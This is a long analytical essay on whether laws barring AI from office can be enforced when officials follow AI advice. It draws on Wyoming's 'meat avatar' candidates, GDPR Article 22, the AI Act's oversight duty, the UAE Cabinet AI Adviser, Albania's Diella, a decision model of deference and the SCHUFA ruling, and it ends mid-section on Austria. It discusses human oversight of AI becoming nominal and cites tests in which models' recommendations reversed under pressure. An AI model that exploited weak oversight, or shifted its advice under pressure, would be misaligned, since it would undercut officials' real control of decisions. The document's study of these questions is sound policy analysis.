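# Can a ban on AI holding executive power be enforced when officials follow its advice?

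## Rules against AI in office and the question advice raises

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have written or proposed rules that bar artificial intelligence (AI) systems from office or reserve certain government decisions for people. The rules vary considerably in what they forbid, but few address an official who lawfully holds office, asks an AI system what to do in each case, and follows its advice.

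Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 on the use of AI in lawmaking. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), the amendment would be added to Article IV of the state constitution, which deals with the legislature, and would invalidate any law if AI had replaced human decision-making in making it. Legislators could still use AI for research, and Krell thought it helpful for compiling, comparing and summarising laws. Two-thirds of each house would have to approve the amendment before it went to the voters. Krell did not explain how to establish that AI had replaced human decision-making in a particular law.

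It is hard to establish whether AI has replaced a human decision-maker. Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot for a bill on tenants' deposits, reads the result, finds it sensible and files it unchanged. The legislator chose the subject and could have rejected the text, but every rule in the bill came from the chatbot. If "decision" means the vote, AI replaces nobody as long as legislators do the voting. If it means working out what the law should contain, AI has replaced the legislator here, but by that definition staff members and lobbyists replace legislators too, since legal experts told NPR that they already write bills that legislators adopt with few or no changes. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that a rule of this kind needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom.

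Krell's amendment concerns lawmaking, but the same difficulty arises for executive authority, which is the legal power to make decisions that carry out the law and bind others, such as awarding a contract, refusing a benefit or ordering a strike. The difficulty may well be worse there, because a single official often makes such decisions one case at a time, with no debate or public vote. Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, while effective authority is control over what is actually decided, whoever holds that right. A legislature can easily deny an AI system formal authority by passing a law, but effective authority depends on what officials do with the advice they get.

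### Three types of rule

Existing rules bar AI from holding a position, bar decisions made by a machine alone, or require a human to take part in the decision.

Section 1357.04 of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill sponsored by Representative Thad Claggett, would bar any AI system from serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a corporation, partnership "or other legal entity", and would make any such appointment void. The bill is not law. As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page listed three hearings before the Technology and Innovation committee in October and November 2025, and nothing later.

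It is doubtful that section 1357.04 would apply to government at all. A city is a legal entity, so on a literal reading the section would cover its officers. But Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research service, summarised the ban as one on leadership positions in "a business entity". The bill also makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for harm that its "recommendation" causes (section 1357.06), and requires owners to supervise any system whose recommendations could affect people's welfare, property or safety (section 1357.07). The drafters evidently expected people to act on AI recommendations, and they assigned liability for any resulting harm without banning the practice.

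A case in Wyoming shows how little a ban on AI holding office forbids. In May 2024 Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, the state capital, filed to run for mayor under the name VIC, short for "Virtual Integrated Citizen", which was also the name of a customised version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Miller was open about the plan. The Hill's *Wyoming mayoral candidate wants AI to run the city* reported that the bot would take in the documents for each item of city business and vote yes or no, and Miller would "pull the lever for it".

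Chuck Gray, Wyoming's Secretary of State, objected in a letter (Wolfson, 2024, *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming’s First AI Candidate*). Gray accepted that Miller was a registered voter and a qualified elector, meaning someone with the legal right to vote and stand, but wrote that VIC was neither and so "an AI bot cannot run for office". The city clerk, Kristina Jones, had already certified the candidacy and disagreed with Gray. Miller had told reporters that the bot was the true candidate, but Jones wrote in a letter quoted by the talk-radio site Wake Up Wyoming that such statements "do not change my analysis". Laramie County then settled the matter by printing Miller's name. The county's *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) announced that he was on the ballot and that no AI candidate was running. Miller came fourth of six in the primary with 327 votes, according to KOWB's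 *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected*.

Miller tried again in 2026, this time for the US Senate and under the single name "Victor". Gray's office rejected the application for breaking the rules on ballot names and asked Miller to confirm that he was a qualified elector and not a bot. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026), a federal court refused on 29 May to suspend the rejection, finding that Miller was unlikely to win the case. Meanwhile, Miller's nephew Landon filed for a seat on the Cheyenne city council under his own full name and got onto the candidate list. McFarland (2026) reported in *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* that both men had promised to serve as "meat avatars", humans who hold the office and hand its decisions to the AI.

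Gray's objections concerned the name on the form and who may stand, not the promise to obey a chatbot. A candidate who filled in the form correctly could make that promise and still run. In Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026), Miller called the avatar arrangement "bulletproof". That is a campaigner's boast, but it seems to be right about rules that bar AI from holding office.

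A ban on decisions made solely by machine regulates how decisions are made, regardless of anyone's title. The best-known example is Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would normally cover the refusal of a benefit but not a general policy or a contract awarded to a company, because the right belongs to individuals and covers decisions about them.

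Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or member state law authorises it. The last exception matters most for governments, because a state can pass a law allowing machines to make a class of decisions, provided the law also includes suitable safeguards for the people affected.

Article 22 restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing "carried out without human intervention". On a literal reading, an official who glances at a score and signs has intervened, so the restriction no longer applies. European courts have had to decide whether that reading is correct, and their rulings need a separate section.

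A law can also require that a person be present and able to act. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as asylum and criminal justice. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That last duty does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

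The article's design requirements all concern what the overseer is able to do. A system may meet them in full even if its overseer, who could reverse any output, has reversed none in five years. The article does mention the danger of over-relying on the output, and says overseers must be able to "remain aware" of their own tendency to do so, but an overseer can be aware of that tendency and still give in to it.

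The United States has a soft requirement of human involvement for nuclear weapons. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, declares it national policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. The wording is "should not", and the section attaches no penalty. It covers only how others execute the President's order and places no limit on the advice behind the decision itself. In the same text, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, which a President would have to rely on.

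These rules differ from laws denying that AI is a legal person, although the two often appear together. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, for instance to own property or be sued. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counts at least nine US states whose legislatures have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

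A law that denies AI legal personhood settles who can own property and who is liable, but not who makes decisions. A benefits office can let software refuse claims without anyone treating the software as a person, because the refusals go out in the office's name. The Ohio bill contains both a denial of personhood (section 1357.02) and the bar on positions (section 1357.04), but a legislature could pass either without the other.

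### How a system without office can shape a decision

Some governments are bringing AI closer to executive decisions while the legislatures described above try to keep it out. Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) more cautiously called its system an adviser. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported the plan in June 2025, and the UAE Cabinet approved the launch of its Cabinet AI Adviser on 2 September 2026.

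The system consists of 32 specialised AI assistants. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, they analyse the policies, programmes and legislation that come before the Cabinet, assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each, compare it with practice abroad, and make recommendations. They also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. Formal authority stays with the ministers, but a system in this position can still shape what the government does in at least four ways.

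An AI system can recommend a decision, either by proposing it or by producing a score that points to it, and leave a person to take it. This is the Cabinet AI Adviser's declared job. The system's influence depends on whether ministers treat its recommendation as one opinion among several or as the answer. In April 2026 the Dubai Media Office announced that over two years the government would assess ministers and directors general on how well and how fast they adopt "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out series of actions by themselves. Adopting a system is not the same as agreeing with it, but the assessment may push ministers towards accepting its recommendations, since they might hesitate to be known for repeatedly overruling it.

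An AI system can set a default, an outcome that takes effect unless a person changes it. If a welfare system stops a payment on Friday unless a caseworker objects, then in a busy week the system may stop the payment even though the caseworker could have prevented it. The UAE government has not described a default of this kind. But at the same meeting the Cabinet approved a second system, "to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework", with the support of agentic AI and the Adviser, for continuity and speed. In such a system, the rules for what happens when a minister does not reply in time would matter a great deal, even though they could look like a scheduling detail.

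A system can also choose which cases or options a person sees. Ministers who receive an assessment of three policies will seldom ask about a fourth. The Dubai Media Office states that the Adviser's recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources", but does not say who approves the set. That person or committee has a good deal of influence over what the Cabinet hears, so some of the effective authority that ministers lose may pass to whoever configures the system rather than to the system itself. A system that tracks how ministries carry out decisions similarly affects which delays ministers notice.

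AI can also draft the decision. Whoever writes the first draft chooses the threshold, the exceptions, the date of entry into force and dozens of other details that nobody will raise at the meeting. Middle East AI News linked the Adviser to trials in early 2025 that sped up the drafting of legislation by up to 70 percent. Saving that much time is a strong reason to use the drafts, but it also means that ministers can receive much more text each week. Unless they spend more time reading, each draft gets less attention.

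If the UAE adopted all three types of rule, the Cabinet AI Adviser would operate much as before. A clause like Ohio's might void its title of "advisory member" of the Cabinet, because the clause covers any "similar role", but the 32 assistants could keep producing the same recommendations without the title. A bar on solely automated decisions would not apply as long as ministers make the decisions, and most Cabinet business does not concern a named individual anyway. A duty like the one in Article 14 would require the government to ensure that ministers can reject the system's proposals, which they presumably already can.

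### When following advice is a mistake

The Adviser does not necessarily govern the UAE, because ministers may ignore it, follow it only where they agree, or follow it because it is usually right. Deference here means adopting a recommendation because it was given, whether or not doing so is wise. Automation bias is mistaken deference, in which a person follows a system's wrong output, or misses a problem it did not flag, despite available contrary evidence. Justified reliance is deference that makes decisions more accurate because the system is right more often than the person.

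Justified reliance and automation bias can occur in the same office in the same week. An official working alone might decide 80 of 100 benefit claims correctly, while a system gets 90 right. If the official adopts every output, 90 decisions will be right and the claimants as a group will be better off, so the reliance is justified. But if the file in four of the ten wrong cases held a payslip that plainly contradicted the output, and the official did not look, the official showed automation bias in those four cases. A better official would follow the system in general and catch the four, but this means reading files that nearly always confirm what the system proposed, and few people keep that up for long.

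In the example, the official who adopts every output has given up effective authority over all 100 claims, including the 90 that came out right. A ban on AI decision-making therefore has a different target from a policy against automation bias. Someone who cares only about accuracy should want the official to defer whenever the system is better, but someone who thinks that people should govern people will object even then, and cannot base the objection on error rates. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that legislators who lean on AI may "abdicate" without thinking problems through, but also that people have biases and limitations of their own and AI might reduce mistakes.

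The law has so far focused mainly on error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe automation bias as a tendency to trust a system's suggestions "overly and unjustifiably", and they think its influence is greatest where the law relies on a human to decide but a machine supplies the direction. They point out that it would be hard to prove in a legal dispute that an overseer relied too much on a system, because this requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many official decisions nobody can say. They also object that the AI Act requires the company that provides the system to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, when the bias arises in the office that uses the system. Research traces it partly to the individuals and the organisation there, not only to the system's design.

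Whether a ban on AI holding executive power can work therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether a court can legally distinguish advice from a decision, and so determine whether the official who signed an order or the AI system made the decision. The second is how far people defer to algorithmic recommendations, and how often they are wrong to. The gap in the rules matters little if officials routinely reject bad advice, but if they hardly ever do, the ban ensures only that a human signs the order.

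To tell whether officials defer to an AI, researchers need to measure the effect of its recommendations, which is how much the chance of a given decision changes when the recommendation changes and the case stays the same. This requires comparing decisions on the same or similar cases with different advice, or with none. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the recommendation, is not enough. If ministers accept 95 percent of what the Cabinet AI Adviser recommends, they may have stopped thinking, or they may be making the same decisions they would have made unaided.

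## When an adviser holds the power: a model of authority

A person with the right to decide can approve nearly everything an adviser proposes without being lazy or biased. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why with a model in which an agent investigates the options and proposes one to a principal, who has the right to choose. They call effective authority "real authority". Most of their examples are companies, but they also remark that the president of a country "really controls only a small number of the decisions" of the executive branch.

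### How the right to decide loses its force

The principal and the agent face at least three projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some are so bad that a person who couldn't tell them apart would rather choose none than pick one at random. With probability e, the agent learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The principal learns the same facts with probability E. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last.

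If the principal has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite project, which is worth B to her, and doesn't need the agent. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well his choice serves her interests. She approves it because αB is better than nothing and choosing blindly herself could be disastrous. If neither has learned the facts, no project goes ahead.

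The agent's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that the principal is uninformed multiplied by the chance that the agent is informed. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, this probability is 0.81, even though the principal could refuse every proposal.

She also chooses how hard to investigate. Knowing the facts gives her B, while relying on the adviser gives her αeB on average, so the gain from knowing is (1 − αe)B. With a mediocre adviser (e and α both 0.5), the gain is 0.75B. With a well-informed adviser whose aims are close to hers (e of 0.95 and α of 0.9), it is 0.145B, about a fifth as much. She therefore has less reason to check a better adviser, and its proposals go through more often.

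Aghion and Tirole note a limit to this result. The principal's right becomes useless only because she prefers the agent's project to no project. If one of the projects would harm her, and the agent can prove what he knows, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. A welfare official could similarly refuse to sign any rejection until the file contains proof that the claimant has another income. Formal authority then keeps some force, but only if the official knows which mistake to rule out and can check the proof easily.

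The model fits AI imperfectly. A human agent works less if he expects his boss to overrule him, which gives the boss a reason to check less. Aghion and Tirole even find that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because their subordinates then believe they won't interfere. Software doesn't need that encouragement, so this reason for leaving the adviser alone doesn't apply to AI. But the main result requires only that the adviser knows more than the principal and that the principal would find it hard to catch up. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) connected the model to AI early on and suggested that it could help researchers analyse how human control affects an AI system's behaviour.

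### Many files and little time

In one version of the model, a principal divides her attention among many agents, so the more agents she supervises, the less she learns about each one's work. An official with many files to review is in much the same position.

Suppose an official has seven hours for 40 files and needs 45 minutes to check one properly, so she can check nine. If a system makes a recommendation on every file and she approves the rest unread, the system settles 31 of the 40, or 78 percent. If her caseload doubles, it settles 71 of 80, or 89 percent. Its share rises even though nobody has given it any more power and the official may be working as hard as before.

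Urgency has a similar effect. When delay would do a lot of harm, the principal in the model investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without looking at all. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives. An officer with two minutes to approve a strike has even less chance to investigate.

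### Why an accurate official might never override

The official could read every file carefully and still have good reason to follow the system. Suppose the cases are yes-or-no questions, with each answer correct half the time. The official working alone is right in 70 percent of cases and the system in 90 percent, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 files, the results would on average look like this:

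| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 630 | 270 |
| System wrong | 70 | 30 |

The two disagree in 340 files, and the system is right in 270 of them, or about 79 percent. An official who wants to be accurate, and can't tell these from the 70 where the system is wrong, should therefore never override it. Following the system every time gives 900 correct decisions, while overriding it in 100 randomly chosen disagreements gives about 841.

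Effective authority has passed to the system in all 1,000 files, but the official shows no automation bias, because she had no evidence that would have identified the system's mistakes. Training on the dangers of over-reliance would make her decisions worse if it persuaded her to override the system more often.

The result changes if the official has information the system lacks. For example, she may have spoken to the claimant's employer in 100 of the 1,000 files and be right in 98 percent of those. To keep her average at 70 percent, she would be right in a little under 67 percent of the others. When her conclusion differs from the system's in one of these 100 files, she is right about 84 percent of the time and should override it.

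This happens surprisingly rarely. She would disagree with the system in about 12 of the 100 files, and overriding it in those cases would raise the number of correct decisions from 900 to 908. A conscientious official who used her private information perfectly would therefore override the system in only about 1.2 percent of all files, and an inspector could easily mistake that for rubber-stamping. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes about people who review the work of AI systems, a record of accept and reject decisions does not show whether an approval was considered or automatic.

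She must also choose the right files to override. If she overrode the same number, picked at random from her disagreements, she would get only 893 right, which is worse than never overriding. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates "reliance loss", which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, from "discrimination loss", which comes from failing to tell which cases it handles better. People seem to have trouble telling which cases those are. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable.

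If the official tends to make mistakes in the same files as the system, they disagree less often, and the system is right in a larger share of the disagreements. If she is wrong in every file that the system gets wrong, they disagree in 200 files and the system is right in all of them. At the opposite extreme, where she is right in all 100 files that the system gets wrong, they disagree in 400 and the system is right in 300. So even the pattern of errors most favourable to her gives her no reason to override the system, unless something in the file indicates that the system is wrong in that case.

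Correlation between her errors and the system's reduces the value of her signature as a second opinion. If their errors are independent, she and the system agree on 660 files and are both wrong on 30 of them, or 4.5 percent. If she makes all of the system's mistakes as well as her own, they agree on 800 files and are both wrong on 100 of those, or 12.5 percent.

An official might try to check one AI system's advice by asking another. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known answers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap probably overstates how much the models share the same flaws, because two good forecasters who both think an event likely will err in the same direction if it doesn't happen. The models are also a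 few generations old. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat matching answers from three models as independent opinions.

Finally, the official and the system may use different standards for a right answer. So far, the system's 90 percent accuracy has been measured by a standard they share. Suppose instead that a welfare agency set up the system to predict which refusals will survive an appeal, while the official wants to pay everyone who is entitled. If the two standards give the same answer in 75 percent of files, and the system errs at the same rate whether or not they agree, then its accuracy by the official's standard is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, or 70 percent. The system no longer has an advantage, even though it is still right 90 percent of the time by the agency's standard.

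In Aghion and Tirole's model this is a low α, and the principal responds by checking more. She can do so only because she knows α. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that this assumption is unrealistic for AI systems, and treats both their aims and their competence as uncertain. An official who overestimates α will check too little and miss the files that could have corrected her. Aghion and Tirole's model also implies that an agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's gains by keeping her poorly informed. This matters even if an AI system has no such motive, because whoever configures it may have one.

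### What the agreement rate hides

Suppose an official's decisions match the system's recommendations in 95 of 100 files. It is tempting to conclude that the system decided 95 cases. But if the official working alone would have matched it in 80, the advice accounts for a net change of 15 files. (The change is net because she might have moved towards the system in 17 files and away from it in two.)

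Those 15 files can still represent a lot of power. Without advice she would have disagreed with the system in 20 files, and now she disagrees in five. If she never moved away from its answer, she gave way in 15 of 20 disagreements. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and leave it undefined when the two agree. By that measure her reliance would be 75 percent, even though the advice changed only 15 percent of the office's decisions.

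An official and an AI system can also often agree without the system influencing the official. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two AI models can agree often just because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. The same could be true of a person and a model. The official may also have influenced the system, if a developer trained the system on the official's past decisions. Aghion and Tirole saw a related problem in counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, because subordinates stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject.

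One way round this is to record what people decide before they see the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes such measures, including the share of initially wrong decisions that people correct when the AI's recommendation is right. But offices rarely record first opinions, and an official who has to write hers down may defend it more stubbornly.

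Random assignment avoids the need for a first opinion. The effect of the recommendation can then be written as:

P(yes | system says yes) − P(yes | system says no)

with the recommendation assigned at random. Here P(yes | system says yes) is the probability that the official decides yes after seeing a recommendation of yes. An official who ignores the system has an effect of 0, and one who always obeys it has an effect of 1. If she approves 85 percent of files when the screen shows yes and 55 percent when it shows no, the effect is 0.30.

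The formula gives the wrong answer unless the advice is randomly assigned. Suppose the official who is right 70 percent of the time never opens the recommendations of the system that is right 90 percent of the time. She would still decide yes in 66 percent of the files where it recommends yes and in 34 percent of those where it recommends no, because both are responding to the same facts. The difference is 0.32, although the system has had no influence on her. Giving officials random advice on pending claims would be indefensible, but auditors could do it with closed or invented files.

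The effect is 1 both for an official who sensibly follows a more accurate system and for one who obeys a system that is wrong half the time, so a large effect does not prove that deference is a mistake.

### Have ministers not always followed experts?

Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, but the formula (1 − E)e applies equally to a treasury economist and a language model. A health minister who approves a vaccine schedule has almost certainly not read the trials. If effective authority must stay with the person who signs, most modern government already breaks the rule, and anyone who objects only to AI advisers needs to explain how they differ from human ones.

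One possible difference is scale. Expert staff are scarce, so they investigate some questions and leave others to the official's own judgement. A system can make a recommendation on every file, which brings e close to 1 throughout the office while E stays the same. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes a similar point about presidents. His lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) estimates that even the most studious presidents could attend to 20 or 30 major issues and had to delegate everything else. An AI system trained on a president's speeches and orders could supply a presidential "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic labels that the president had never considered.

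But scale alone is a weak reply. The United States government employs nearly three million people, who together already make far more decisions than any president could follow. If a million files went to thousands of advisers who thought differently, no single adviser would have much power.

The reply becomes stronger when all the offices use the same adviser. If three offices each wrongly reject 10 percent of eligible applicants and their errors are independent, an eligible person who applies to all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If the offices follow the same system and it gives the same answer each time, that chance rises to 100 in 1,000, although no office has become less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work on this problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker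 and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Bommasani and colleagues later developed a measure of how far different systems exclude the same people.

A shared adviser has advantages too. It treats like cases alike, and an engineer who finds a mistake can correct it everywhere at once. Human experts aren't fully independent either, since many studied the same textbooks. Little evidence so far suggests that AI advice has made expert judgement more uniform. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and detected no shift towards the models' answers after accounting for forecasters' movement towards the truth. But the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and skilled forecasters are probably among the people least likely to copy a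 chatbot.

The most convincing reply is that officials have less control over a commercial AI adviser than over a human one. A minister can question an expert, ask for a rival's opinion or appoint someone else, and experts have professional reputations and consciences. With a commercial AI system, the vendor makes many of the important choices. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits another company has set. The organisation can change its prompts and procedures, but not the system's training.

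Park tested how firm those limits are with 20 business dilemmas. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must decide whether to halt production. With neutral wording, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the option that fitted their vendors' stated values, such as halting production. Park then added pressure from shareholders, a crisis or competitors. The majority recommendation reversed in 25 percent of the combinations of dilemma and pressure for the OpenAI model, and in 1.7 percent for Claude. Ministers who relied on such an adviser would not have chosen how firm it was, and its firmness would vary by vendor, even if many of them would be glad that it refused to risk food safety.

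Training can also change whose interests a model puts first. Park asked two versions of Meta's Llama model to rank five groups affected by a business decision. The version without Meta's later training ranked shareholders first in 69 percent of its answers. The version with that training did so in 28 percent, and most often ranked customers first. A government that adopted either version would get the model's priorities along with its analysis, probably without knowing it.

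Control could pass to a president as well as to a vendor. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent with no ambition of its own is a perfect instrument for whoever controls its design. Rozenshtein worries about this because career officials limit what a president can do when they object, delay or insist on their professional judgement, and a system that carried the president's preferences into every agency would remove that limit. Someone who thinks an elected president should control the whole executive branch might welcome the change, but it would still transfer a lot of power away from the officials whose names are on the decisions.

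Human advisers can serve hidden interests too, and the law has had to deal with people who actually make the decisions. A government can depend less on a vendor by training and running its own model, a case Park's experiments don't cover. The government then controls the training, but the minister who receives the advice may be no better able to judge it.

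## Court rulings on automated advice

Courts in Albania, the European Union, Austria, the Netherlands and the US state of Wisconsin have considered whether a person or a machine made a decision. They used quite different tests, and most had little evidence of how people treated the machine's output.

### Albania's virtual minister

Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced Diella in September 2025 as an "AI minister" that would oversee public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026). Diella appears in two presidential decrees from that month, one appointing the Prime Minister and the other the Council of Ministers. Under the decrees, Rama took responsibility for Diella, and he later gave it part of his speaking time in parliament, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported.

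Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages on Diella. They argued that the President had created a new kind of ministry, given the Prime Minister a responsibility with no basis in law, and bypassed the constitution's guarantees for appointing ministers.

The court ruled on 8 October 2026, and Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed its statement. The judges noted that they had never dealt with AI before. They stated broadly that the use of AI cannot change the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. They then rejected the challenge without applying this principle to anything Diella does.

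The constitution limits the cases the court may hear, and the judges considered three possible grounds for hearing this one. The court may review acts that lay down general rules, but the judges found that the passages on Diella affected only the Prime Minister and created no new powers or structures. It may settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies were not a party to any such dispute. It may also check whether an official is eligible for office, but the judges found that Diella was not an official, regardless of what the decrees called it. The decrees therefore stayed in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported.

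The full judgment followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges' description of Diella as a program with no body, legal capacity or rights of its own, to which the rules on eligibility for office cannot apply. They called it an instrument for processing data in procurement and tenders. They also found that no ministry existed, because Diella has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the passages down as unconstitutional.

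The majority was probably right that software cannot be a minister. But this finding left the court with no office-holder to review, so it never reached the question of influence. Suppose Diella ranked the bidders for each contract and procurement officers always chose the first name on the list. The officers would keep their formal authority, and "instrument" would still be an accurate description of Diella. The court's reasoning would be the same if the officers ignored every ranking, so it can't be used to tell whether effective authority has moved from the officers to Diella.

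The principle that a tool cannot "transfer" public powers is also ambiguous. It may only describe the law, in which case an official who copies a ranking still holds the power and has done nothing wrong. Or it may forbid officials to let software decide in practice, in which case someone has to examine what they do. The judges didn't have to choose between these readings, because they rejected the case on other grounds. A company that lost a tender might force them or another court to choose by challenging one contract, pointing to a named official and asking who actually compared the offers.

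### A credit score that counts as a decision

The leading case on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU rule on solely automated decisions, concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that sells scores estimating how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A government that uses AI advice could likewise argue that its officials make the decisions.

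The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023 that it can.

The judges read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On whether a score affects people significantly enough, the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases".

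This reasoning gets around the word "solely", which had looked like the weak point of Article 22. The judges treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score as a decision in itself, made before the bank's refusal. No human takes part in that calculation, and nothing a bank employee does afterwards can change how the score was produced.

The judges treated the score itself as a decision mainly because of the risk of circumvention. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions because the bank decides. OQ would also lose her right to learn the logic behind the score. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation, since it had made no decision, and the bank generally couldn't give one, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

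The Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A score that plays this role is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covers it, such as a national law with suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law met this condition, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

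The English and German texts describe the required degree of influence differently. The English text uses "draws strongly" and, at one point, "a determining role". The German text, which is authentic because the case came from a German court, uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively". An official who gives a recommendation a lot of weight but often departs from it might be drawing strongly on it in the ordinary English sense, but it is much less clear that the recommendation is decisive.

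There was little proof that automated advice influenced lenders' decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the Court of Justice relied on the referring court's description of what lenders do. That is normal in this procedure, because the national court finds the facts and the Court of Justice interprets the law. But it means the judges who gave the best-known European ruling on automated advice did not themselves measure how much lenders defer to such advice.

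The finding about refusals, like any agreement rate, can't show how much the score affected banks' decisions. A bank might have refused nearly all the low scorers without seeing their scores, because their incomes were too low. The judges' reasoning would still apply in that case.

The finding also did not cover people with high scores. A bank might automatically reject every applicant with a low score and carefully review the rest. Under the Court's reasoning, the score could then count as a decision for the rejected applicants but only as advice for the others.

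### The Austrian employment service

SCHUFA and the banks are separate companies, but a public office often runs its own system and employs the people who use it. Austria's courts had to decide whether the SCHUFA test also applies to such an office.

The Austrian employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice, began developing a system in 2016 to help its advisers judge job-seekers' chances of finding work. The system calculates the probability that a person will be employed for a certain number of days within a set period. It uses ten inputs, including age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments and caring duties, and places each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. The inputs do not include motivation, addiction, debts or housing. Advisers were supposed to use the result to start a conversation, then settle on a plan of support.

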